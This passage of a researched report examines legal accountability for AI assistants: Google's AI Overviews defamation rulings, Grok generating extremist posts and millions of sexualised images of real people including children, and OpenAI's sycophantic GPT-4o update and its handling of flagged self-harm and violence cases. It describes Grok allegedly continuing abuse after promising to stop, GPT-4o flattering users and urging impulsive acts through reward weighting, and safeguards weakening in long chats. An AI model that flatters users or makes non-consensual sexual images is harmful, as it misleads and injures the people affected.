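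Law professor Eugene Volokh concludes in *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany Allowing Liability Against Google AI* that Google could be liable for its AI text even though it would not be liable for ordinary search results. A company could reply that its model only recombines other people's writing in response to a user's question. That reply is more persuasive when a summary closely repeats an accusation from a real page. It is hard to apply to Wolf River's case, because Wolf River says none of the cited pages contained the accusation.

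The courts have not settled whether Section 230 covers what AI models generate. Google did not rely on it in its motion against Starbuck, so Adams did not need to consider it. In *Bouck*, a case about advertising on social media, a court accepted at an early stage that a platform's generative tools could make it a "creator" of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) stresses that other courts need not follow that ruling.

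Even a company that Section 230 protects may now have to spend longer defending itself in court. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that the law provides a defence against liability but not immunity from lawsuits. In *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, Masnick (2026) objects that the law was valuable mainly because it ended baseless lawsuits early. The case was not about AI text, but the court's reasoning could affect the cost of lawsuits over AI text.

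### A German order, and the cost of silence

A Munich court has gone further than any of the American ones. On 28 May 2026 it held Google directly liable for AI Overviews that falsely linked companies to fraud, and ordered it to stop spreading the claims. Each breach can cost Google up to €250,000, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reported that after the companies sent Google a formal warning, a search on 10 February still produced much the same answer.

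Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. According to Connor, writing for the German broadcaster DW, the judges disagreed because the summary was "a self-contained statement" that gave readers no sign it was unreliable. Google said it would appeal, so the ruling was not yet final.

An order of this kind leaves Google to decide how to comply, and the cheapest way is to block more than the false sentence. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that answer engines will become cautious and stop naming businesses whose details are ambiguous. This is a trade journalist's prediction, not a measurement, but companies do have an incentive to block too much. A company that receives a complaint may not know whether the statement is false, and suppressing it costs less than investigating or defending a lawsuit. Politicians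 and businesses with something to hide could exploit that to get true statements removed.

The Minnesota attorney general really had sued other solar companies over their sales practices, and a homeowner about to sign a contract with one of them had good reason to know. If Google left lawsuits out of all its summaries about solar companies, it would protect Wolf River but hide that warning. Blocking only the claims about Wolf River would avoid most of this harm, but Google would have to test the block against many wordings and lift it if the attorney general ever did sue the company.

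## Grok on X: one group as developer and operator

Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, bought the social network X in March 2025. One group therefore trains the model, writes its instructions, runs the service and keeps the records, so it never has to wait for a supplier to repair a fault. Grok nevertheless produced extremist posts in May and July 2025 and, around New Year 2026, large numbers of sexualised images of real people, some of them children. X took 16 days to restrict the feature behind those images. The European Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 and had not reached a decision by December.

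### Extremist posts and two explanations

On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering questions on X about unrelated topics, such as baseball, with remarks about the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt that morning without authorisation. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

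Less than eight weeks later, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and apologised. This time xAI blamed an update that had brought back old instructions to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to worry about causing offence. When extremists wrote to Grok, it gave extremist replies. The instructions stayed active for 16 hours.

Neither explanation concerned the model itself. An operator can rewrite an instruction within minutes, so it can fix one failure quickly and cause another just as quickly. The safeguards xAI promised in May did not stop the July update, and removing the old instructions did not end the problem. In November Grok repeated, in French, the Holocaust deniers' claim that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were used for disinfection. In January 2026 AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, found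 illegal Nazi and Islamic State material among Grok's images (*Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*, 2026).

### Sixteen days of undressing

X offered users a feature for altering real photographs on 29 December 2025, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users typed requests such as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes", AFP reported in *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). A stranger could post such a request beneath a woman's photograph, and Grok would reply with the altered picture where her followers could see it.

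On 9 January X limited the feature to paying users, which reduced the number of people who could abuse it but didn't stop subscribers. On 14 January X announced technical measures, which also applied to subscribers, to stop the Grok account from putting real people into revealing clothes. X also blocked the feature in places where such images are illegal, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok altogether.

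These measures fixed only part of the service. A week later, Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted that the standalone Grok app reportedly still undressed real people. In the second half of January, nine Reuters reporters tested the chatbot with clothed photographs of themselves and each other. Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of their first 55 requests and 29 of the next 43, a fall that could be chance. It did so even when the reporters told it that the person had not consented. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) still cited this finding in October. Reuters also found that Grok's public account had stopped producing such images in bulk, but the chatbot continued to produce them in private chats.

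### How a sample of 20,000 became three million

Unlike most assistants, Grok posted its pictures publicly, so several groups could collect and classify them. The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit.

Grok generated about 4.6 million images on X between 29 December and 8 January. CCDH sorted a random sample of 20,000 with the help of AI. It classed 12,995 (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and The New York Times (2026) reported that 101 were sexualised images of children. Each sampled image represents about 231 in the full set, so these counts scale to about 3 million sexualised images and about 23,000 sexualised images of children.

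The count is an estimate from a random sample in which 101 images were found, so the true figure probably lies between about 19,000 and 28,000. This range accounts for chance in the sampling but not for mistakes in judging whether a picture is sexualised or how old someone is. CCDH did not assess whether people had consented to the edits, so three million is not a count of victims. The law scholar Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 is the middle of the range, and a sexualised image does not always meet the legal definition of abuse material.

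Other counts used different methods. The New York Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to classify them as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a one-day count by Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people).

| Source | Images examined | Finding |
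|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger, clothed or not |
| Oh | One day's posts by Grok | About 6,700 suggestive or undressed images an hour |
| The New York Times | 525,000 | 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 8,300 an hour |
| CCDH | 20,000 | 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 11,400 an hour |

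CCDH's figure is highest partly because it includes men and children. The definitions also differ, but all three hourly rates are in the thousands, so the scale does not depend on one group's method. The estimate for children is less certain because it is based on far fewer images.

Engadget reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January, the day after X announced its technical measures to stop new images. If the sample was typical, several thousand such images remained online.

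### What the DSA requires of a large platform

The DSA puts the Commission in charge of supervising platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X. Every year, Article 34 requires these platforms to assess the serious risks that arise from their service and "related systems", including the spread of illegal content, harm to minors and gender-based violence. They must also assess these risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. Article 35 requires platforms to reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, such as redesigning a feature or testing their algorithms.

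Article 37 also requires a yearly audit by a firm that the platform chooses and pays. The law limits ties between the two. For example, the auditor cannot work for the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform must give the auditor the data and answers it needs. If the audit opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the recommendations or justify not following them.

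Article 40 lets outside researchers approved by a national authority request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. A wider group of researchers can request data that is already public on the platform. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Most of this depends on the first document, which the platform writes about itself. If the platform leaves out a risk, it plans no measure against that risk, and an auditor has no measure to check.

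### Three reports without Grok

Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned or assessed Grok, although X had built the chatbot into its platform. She also studied the legal and technical links between X and Grok, which X might describe as a separate product of a separate company. She found that Grok comes in three variants and concluded that it was either part of X's own service or a related system, so X should have assessed it.

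The reports also covered the protection of minors narrowly, dealing mainly with checking users' ages and controlling children's access to X. Age checks would not help a child who appears in an altered photograph but has never opened X. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread a "low risk item" because X had controls in place.

The timing gives X a partial defence. If it followed the yearly schedule, it finished the third report before it launched the editing feature on 29 December 2025, so it could not have covered that feature in the report. But Article 34 also requires an assessment before a risky launch. Grok was already producing images and had failed publicly in May and July, so an assessor could have seen, without predicting the exact feature, that the chatbot could spread illegal content.

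An auditor should be able to spot such an omission by comparing the risk report with the website, but could miss it by checking only whether X had followed its own procedure. Vergnolle's article covers X's own reports but not its auditors' opinions, so it does not show whether any auditor objected.

Researchers faced obstacles too. Marsh, who leads technical research at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked the group's research into such images, a problem he says goes well beyond Grok. X had also sued CCDH in 2023 over earlier research. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, and X appealed. The groups that counted Grok's images in January could do so mainly because Grok had published them.

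### What X says in its defence

In January 2026 X put the responsibility on its users, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. He also said that Grok refused illegal requests, and that if someone tricked it into doing something unexpected, the company fixed the bug immediately.

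CCDH counted sexualised images, a broader category than naked ones, so Musk's statement does not directly contradict its figures. The comparison with uploading is weaker, because someone who uploads an abusive picture must first have it or know how to make it, whereas Grok made the picture for anyone who could type a short sentence. Punishing users one by one also does little to slow a service that produces thousands of such images an hour. Reuters' reporters did not need to trick Grok; they openly told it that the person had not agreed.

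Vergnolle attributes the failure to the group's priorities. In her view, Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Citing internal documents, she writes that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. The estimate comes from a marketing firm and may be well off, but the team would be tiny even for a much smaller service.

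Her explanation fits the way the work was divided. The pharmacy in the first section's example could not retrain its model, and OpenAI could not see the child holding the Kumma bear. xAI and X had the requests, pictures and complaints, and they controlled every layer of the assistant, but they lacked an outside company with a reason to stop them, as OpenAI had stopped FoloToy.

### Two investigations and an unrelated fine

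On 5 December 2025, three weeks before the image feature appeared, the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. The fine was for misleading blue ticks on accounts, a poor public archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data, and did not concern Grok's output. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with EU rules, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The plan presumably addresses those earlier breaches, since the Commission had not yet found any breach in the Grok case.

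Since 26 January 2026, the Commission has been examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. Vergnolle calls the case a stress test of the DSA because child abuse images are more clearly illegal than other harmful content.

The Commission's case against Meta suggests how long the Grok case may take. The Commission opened it in April 2024 and published preliminary findings about scam advertisements on 3 December 2026 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can now inspect the file and reply before any final decision. At the same speed, preliminary findings about Grok would arrive in August 2028. The Commission may move faster when children are at risk, but in the meantime X has no finding to answer. The substance of the Meta case is less favourable to X, because the Commission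 objected that Meta's analysis of the risk was inadequate and largely unchanged through four annual reports, and X's reports did not mention Grok at all.

Britain's regulator, Ofcom, was the first to act. It contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act a week later. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, describes the case as open and now limited to X's duties concerning illegal content. By then, Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, which would set out a suspected breach and let the company respond. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

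Ofcom has already found during its investigation that some accounts without a verified age could still see pornography on X in certain circumstances, and X changed its systems at once. But this fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that prompted the investigation.

Ofcom's powers are also limited because the Act generally does not cover images that a chatbot makes in a private exchange without searching the internet, as Ofcom (2026) explained in February. The Act covers such images only if they are pornographic, in which case the service must check users' ages, or if users can share them with each other on the service. Ofcom could therefore investigate illegal images shared on X but not the creation of the same images in the standalone Grok app, where Reuters' and Engadget's findings suggest the fix was weakest. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British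 data protection law, is investigating both X and xAI.

In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site or advertisers to leave it. Its online safety director wrote to a parliamentary committee in October that it can do this only while the breach continues. A company that withdrew a feature under pressure would therefore avoid such an order, even if it could easily restore the feature. Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, suggested that the committee consider a new power to require interim action in urgent cases. The DSA already gives the Commission such a power.

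### The EU ban on "nudification" tools

The EU responded to the scandal with an investigation and a new rule. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, with narrow exceptions under national law for purposes such as medicine or science.

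According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the developer is liable if the system's purpose is to produce the prohibited images, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Misuse alone does not put a general image generator in breach of the rule. The safeguards must also serve to correct "observed or reported misuse", according to Radel-Cormann's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026). Repeated failure is therefore evidence against the developer. A company that hears about undressed images and leaves the system unchanged can no longer rely on having had reasonable safeguards at launch.

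The ban is not retroactive, so it cannot be used to penalise the many images made in January 2026. It may also leave out much of the same behaviour in future, because it covers only intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, and a picture of a colleague in a bikini may show neither. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

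Responsibility for enforcing the ban against Grok is unusually clear. The AI Office, part of the Commission, has sole authority over an AI system when the same group builds both the system and its model, or when the system is embedded in a very large platform. Grok on X meets both conditions. The three laws differ in what they reach:

| Law | Enforcer for X or Grok | What it covers | Maximum fine |
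|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | Commission | Risks from X, and from Grok if it belongs to X or is a related system | 6% of turnover |
| Online Safety Act | Ofcom | Illegal images that users share on X | £18 million or 10% of revenue |
| AI Act ban | AI Office | Systems that generate intimate images without consent | €35 million or 7% of turnover |

The ban may be harder to enforce against specialised "nudifier" websites than against Grok. Nine of the ten most popular sites were still online in the EU on the afternoon the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Only one, which was subject to Estonian law, appeared to have closed. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million from the EU. Green members of the European Parliament commissioned the research to press for enforcement. It shows that most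 of the sites did not close voluntarily, but a check on the first day cannot show how the ban will work in a year.

### App stores as gatekeepers

When an app's maker will not act, the app store can remove the app. Apple and Google decide which apps most people can easily install on their phones, which gives them the kind of power over app makers that OpenAI had over FoloToy. Their stores also count as very large platforms under the DSA, so both companies must assess and reduce the risks from their own stores.

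On 2 December the Commission formally asked Apple, Google and Meta for information about nudification apps on their services. It asked the app stores and the search engine how they had assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and what they were doing to keep users from downloading illegal apps. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* describes app stores as often the main route to these tools and search engines as another. Such a request obliges the companies to explain themselves to an authority that can fine them, though it is not an accusation.

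In January 2026 three US senators asked Apple and Google to use this power against Grok by removing the X and Grok apps until the company behind them had dealt with the images, but both apps stayed available. Removing an obscure nudifier has few consequences for a store, but removing X would have cut off new users who wanted it for news or conversation and risked a public fight with Musk. The stores also normally take a share of subscriptions that people buy inside apps, and from 9 January the image feature was available only to subscribers. Removal would not have affected X's website or the apps already on people's phones.

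### What the people in the pictures could obtain

Removal is the quickest recourse. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act in the United States has required platforms to delete an intimate image, including an AI-generated one, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties, but the Act does not let victims sue a platform that fails to comply. In Britain, under-18s can use the Report Remove service, and adults can contact the Revenge Porn Helpline.

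Removal deals with only one picture at a time, so while Grok still made such pictures, a woman could have one deleted in the morning and find another in the afternoon. People who request these pictures are now also accountable under British law, which has made it illegal since 6 February 2026 to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent.

Some victims have gone to court. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York in January 2026, alleging that Grok had acknowledged her objection and promised to stop, then continued to produce sexualised images of her. If that is true, she complained to Grok itself, which could not change its own rules. xAI sued her in Texas, arguing that X's terms of service required her to bring any claim there. A victim with an X account may therefore first have to argue about where she can sue, whereas Holmen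 could complain about ChatGPT regardless of OpenAI's terms.

Other claimants go further. Vergnolle cites a complaint that xAI failed to install "industry-standard guardrails", and an accusation that the company trained Grok on child abuse images. Both remain allegations. The claimants avoid one difficulty that Wolf River Electric and Starbuck faced, because the feature visibly produced the altered photographs and the claimants need not prove that anyone believed a false statement. Section 230 may also protect X less than usual, because Grok created the images itself.

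In the EU, the new ban also lets individuals complain to the authorities, through an online tool where the AI Office is responsible, or go directly to court. Either way, a victim must first find out that the picture exists. X can find these images much more easily because Grok's own account posted them, but the Take It Down Act does not require X to warn the people shown in them.

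## ChatGPT: a company that monitors its own assistant and decides what to do

OpenAI both develops and operates ChatGPT, so it can see conversations that no outsider sees and can change any layer of the assistant. It also runs automated systems that look for signs of danger in those conversations. In three cases in 2025, OpenAI alone decided what to do about the warning signs. In April it withdrew a faulty update within days. A family alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of a teenager's messages before his suicide that same month but never stopped a conversation. In June the company closed the account of a woman who later killed eight people, but did not tell the police.

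### A flattering update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please people even when they were wrong or upset. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

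The fault came from training. OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them on qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update it added a score based on users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new score and several other changes had together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

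Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a man writes that he is furious with his boss and will resign tomorrow. A cautious answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main measure and 3 on popularity, while an enthusiastic answer scores 5 and 9. If the main measure counts for 80%, the cautious answer wins 7.0 to 5.8. If the two measures count equally, the enthusiastic answer wins 7.0 to 5.5. Training then makes the model more enthusiastic, although nobody decided it should flatter people.

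The update did well in most of OpenAI's checks before release. It generally scored well in standard tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests mostly concerned malicious users. None of these tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

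Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had reacted well, and later said this was "the wrong call". The users' approval was poor evidence because users are likely to approve of a model that flatters them.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday and spent two days monitoring how people used the new version and what they said about it. By Sunday it could see the problem, and that night it changed the system prompt, which removed much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

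OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to announce even small updates. It also promised to block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. Users cannot enforce these promises, although OpenAI has since agreed to let outside assessors examine some of its work. Everything the public knows about the overruled testers comes from OpenAI, which was unusually frank but chose what to disclose. In its account, the company did not mention any help for people who had acted on the model's bad advice.

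### Adam Raine's flagged messages

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, about two weeks before the update, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. When OpenAI withdrew the update, it returned users to an older version of GPT-4o, probably much like the one Adam had used. The rollback would not have corrected any fault in that version.

Adam's parents found his conversations with ChatGPT when they searched his devices after his death. In August 2025 they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for damages and an order requiring better safeguards. No court has yet decided whether their allegations are true.

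The family's lawyers at Edelson PC allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores details about users, had recorded his age. According to the lawyers, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with Adam, although ChatGPT automatically refused requests for copyrighted text.

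The lawyers present these scores as OpenAI's own records. But OpenAI also offers its moderation tool to outside programmers, so the court may have to establish which scores the company recorded while Adam was alive. It may also have to establish whether any employee saw them or any program acted on them.

The tool also allegedly gave a self-harm score of 0% to the last photograph Adam uploaded, shortly before he died, even though months of earlier messages made its meaning clear. The lawyers argue that OpenAI could have analysed whole conversations instead of single messages, and that this "would have revealed textbook warning signs". This allegation concerns what OpenAI could have known rather than what it knew.

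The family also accuses OpenAI of weakening ChatGPT's rules on self-harm. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss the subject, but that in May 2024 OpenAI told it to give users space to feel heard and not to end the conversation. In February 2025 OpenAI allegedly removed self-harm from its list of forbidden content and told the model to "take extra care" instead. Such a change is defensible, because a flat refusal may leave someone in distress feeling rejected, but it requires a model that stays safe throughout a long conversation.

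GPT-4o may not have been that model. The lawyers cite a document that OpenAI published in August 2025 with GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o. According to the document, GPT-4o passed 100% of single-question tests about self-harm instructions, but only 73.5% of tests that were conversations of several rounds. The longer tests may have been harder in other ways, but the result fits OpenAI's admission that month that its safeguards can weaken in long exchanges, a problem that also mattered in the tests of the Kumma bear.

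### OpenAI's answer, and the case now

OpenAI told the court in November 2025 that Adam's death was a tragedy but that ChatGPT had not caused it. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also said Adam had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used the chatbot. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the family's original complaint had quoted only "selective portions" of the chats. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them confidential.

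Both sides' numbers may be right. More than 100 suggestions to seek help support OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT tried to protect Adam. They also suggest that the signs of danger were clear enough to trigger a response more than 100 times, yet the conversations continued. The family will have to show that this response was inadequate. They will also have to show that a better one would probably have made a difference, which is much harder to prove.

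In February 2026 a judge grouped the Raines' case with 11 others about ChatGPT (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. Grouping the cases lets families share evidence and avoids contradictory rulings, but it can delay those who sued early. The order paused all 12 cases until a new judge took over.

In August, that judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the claimants' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Four more people sued in October, and the organisation behind their lawsuits expects those cases to join the group. The Raines' case does not appear to have reached trial by December 2026, more than 15 months after it began.

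### The account OpenAI closed before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 a woman killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then shot herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

Two weeks after the shooting, Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa. They told the company to change its practices quickly or face legislation, The Logic reported. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, replied in a letter to Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence. O'Leary (2026) explained that an automated system had detected the account and that OpenAI had then sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account for breaking its rules but did not report it,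 because it had not found the "credible and imminent planning" it required for a report.

Closing the shooter's account may not have ended her access to ChatGPT. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

OpenAI has since loosened its threshold, so reviewers can now refer a case to the police even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account if it discovered it today. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the automated systems' thresholds.

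O'Leary wrote in her letter that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with experts "several months ago", so it may have adopted the looser threshold before the attack. She did not mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had closed under the old threshold. Such a review might have led OpenAI to report the shooter in time, though nobody knows whether the police would have prevented the attack. Solomon later announced that OpenAI would recheck earlier cases, but the company did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

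The public still relies mostly on OpenAI's account of what its reviewers knew. In September 2026 an American journalist revealed some of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, and Canada's federal government said they raised "serious questions", according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). British Columbia's privacy commissioner had asked OpenAI in February for information about the shooter's interactions with ChatGPT. OpenAI did not comply, and the commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to hand over the information. OpenAI then asked a court to review the order, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Canadian Press, 2026).

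### How many false alarms

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. A program that looks for such signs will also flag novelists, nurses and people worried about a friend. The Raines' lawyers cite OpenAI documentation that puts the accuracy of its tool for detecting self-harm at up to 99.8%.

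Suppose a program correctly classified 99.8% of people at risk and 99.8% of everyone else. Among 800 million weekly users, it would correctly flag about 1.2 million and wrongly flag about 1.6 million, so more than half of its warnings would be false. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each warning, OpenAI would need nearly 6,000 full-time reviewers.

People planning a shooting are far rarer. If there were 1,000 of them among those 800 million users, an equally accurate program would flag about 1,600 innocent people for every real attacker, too many in total for any police force to investigate.

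These numbers are a good reason not to send every flag to the police, but they do not explain what happened in either case. An account with 377 flags over several months is much rarer than an account with one, so a program that waited for repeated flags would raise fewer false alarms. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's program had already picked out one user among hundreds of millions, and the company had sent her account for human review. Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, write that the automated systems had flagged her conversations several times.

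### Whether a company must act on a warning

The law does not yet make clear when a company must warn the police about violence. Since 1976 California's courts have required therapists to take reasonable steps when a patient seriously threatens someone else, but OpenAI is not a therapist. Some newer state laws on companion chatbots require a response when a user mentions suicide, but they do not settle when the police must be told about a threat to others.

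OpenAI denies that it had a duty to warn anyone before a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company also told the court it could not have known what the gunman planned. That argument would be harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI had found the account and considered calling the police.

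The Canadian law professor Michael Geist opposes a wider duty to report. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026), he argues that a low threshold for reporting would expose innocent people to police investigations and encourage companies to watch their users more closely. The same rule could then spread to emails and documents stored online. He thinks OpenAI should be judged on its procedures and whether it followed them. He would require AI companies to publish their standards for reporting users and the number of reports they make each year.

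Some users already object to the current level of monitoring. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two people accuse OpenAI of letting outside companies review conversations without users' consent. An unexpected police visit can also make a mental health crisis worse. The news aggregator Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"* reports that, after the Raines sued, OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

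Owen and Hayes want Canada to include chatbots in a revised Online Harms Act, which would let the law set some of the standards OpenAI now sets for itself. Geist's proposal would not necessarily do this. In June 2025, OpenAI appears to have followed a procedure it had written itself. Yearly totals would show how often the company called the police, but not whether it was right to leave a particular account unreported.

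Privacy is a strong reason not to read more conversations, but a weaker reason not to act once a reviewer has read them, because the intrusion has already happened. A mistaken report could still do harm. A duty to act need not always mean calling the police. If a teenager is at risk, OpenAI could end a dangerous line of conversation, ask a trained person to look at the account or contact a parent. It could reserve the police for serious threats to other people.

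A law could also require companies to record why they did not report a dangerous account, and to reconsider that decision whenever they change their threshold for reporting. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI could have done this without reading any more private conversations.

### Demands from the states and the Federal Trade Commission

In June 2026 several US states subpoenaed OpenAI for evidence about the safety of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI promised to respond "constructively" and said it already had protections in place, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026).

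Some states have gone further and sued OpenAI. Florida's attorney general had opened a criminal investigation by May, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026), and the state filed its suit in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) analyses the separate but coordinated lawsuits that eight more attorneys general filed on 14 October. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

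The states also cite the sycophancy of some OpenAI models as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them talking. OpenAI had described the sycophancy of April 2025 as an unintended result of training. The states can now ask for internal records, which could help a court decide between these explanations.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began its own investigation in the summer of 2026. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The agency has not yet accused OpenAI of breaking the law in this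 investigation.

All these authorities can make OpenAI answer questions, which its users and outside testers cannot. But they act for the public, and a grieving family gets little from them directly.

| Body | What it can do | What it cannot give an individual |
|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general | Demand evidence; ask a court for penalties, changes to the product and sometimes refunds | A decision on that person's own claim |
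| FTC | Demand documents and testimony; order a company to stop unfair or deceptive practices | Damages for an injury or a death |
| British Columbia's privacy commissioner | Order a company to produce records and change how it handles personal data | Compensation |
| Civil court | Award damages; order a company to do something or stop | Help before the person knows there is a reason to sue |

A family that wants compensation therefore has to go to court itself. Several victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting and their families have sued OpenAI. British Columbia's government may also have sued. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reported in September that the province was suing in California, but five weeks later the Canadian Press reported only that the province was pursuing legal options.

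A court can act quickly when someone knows about the danger in advance. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fuelled his delusions about her. OpenAI had already suspended his account. The following week a judge ordered the company to keep it locked until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Adam's parents could not have asked for such an order because they did not know about his conversations until after he died.

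## Character.AI: what remains of accountability when the company goes bankrupt

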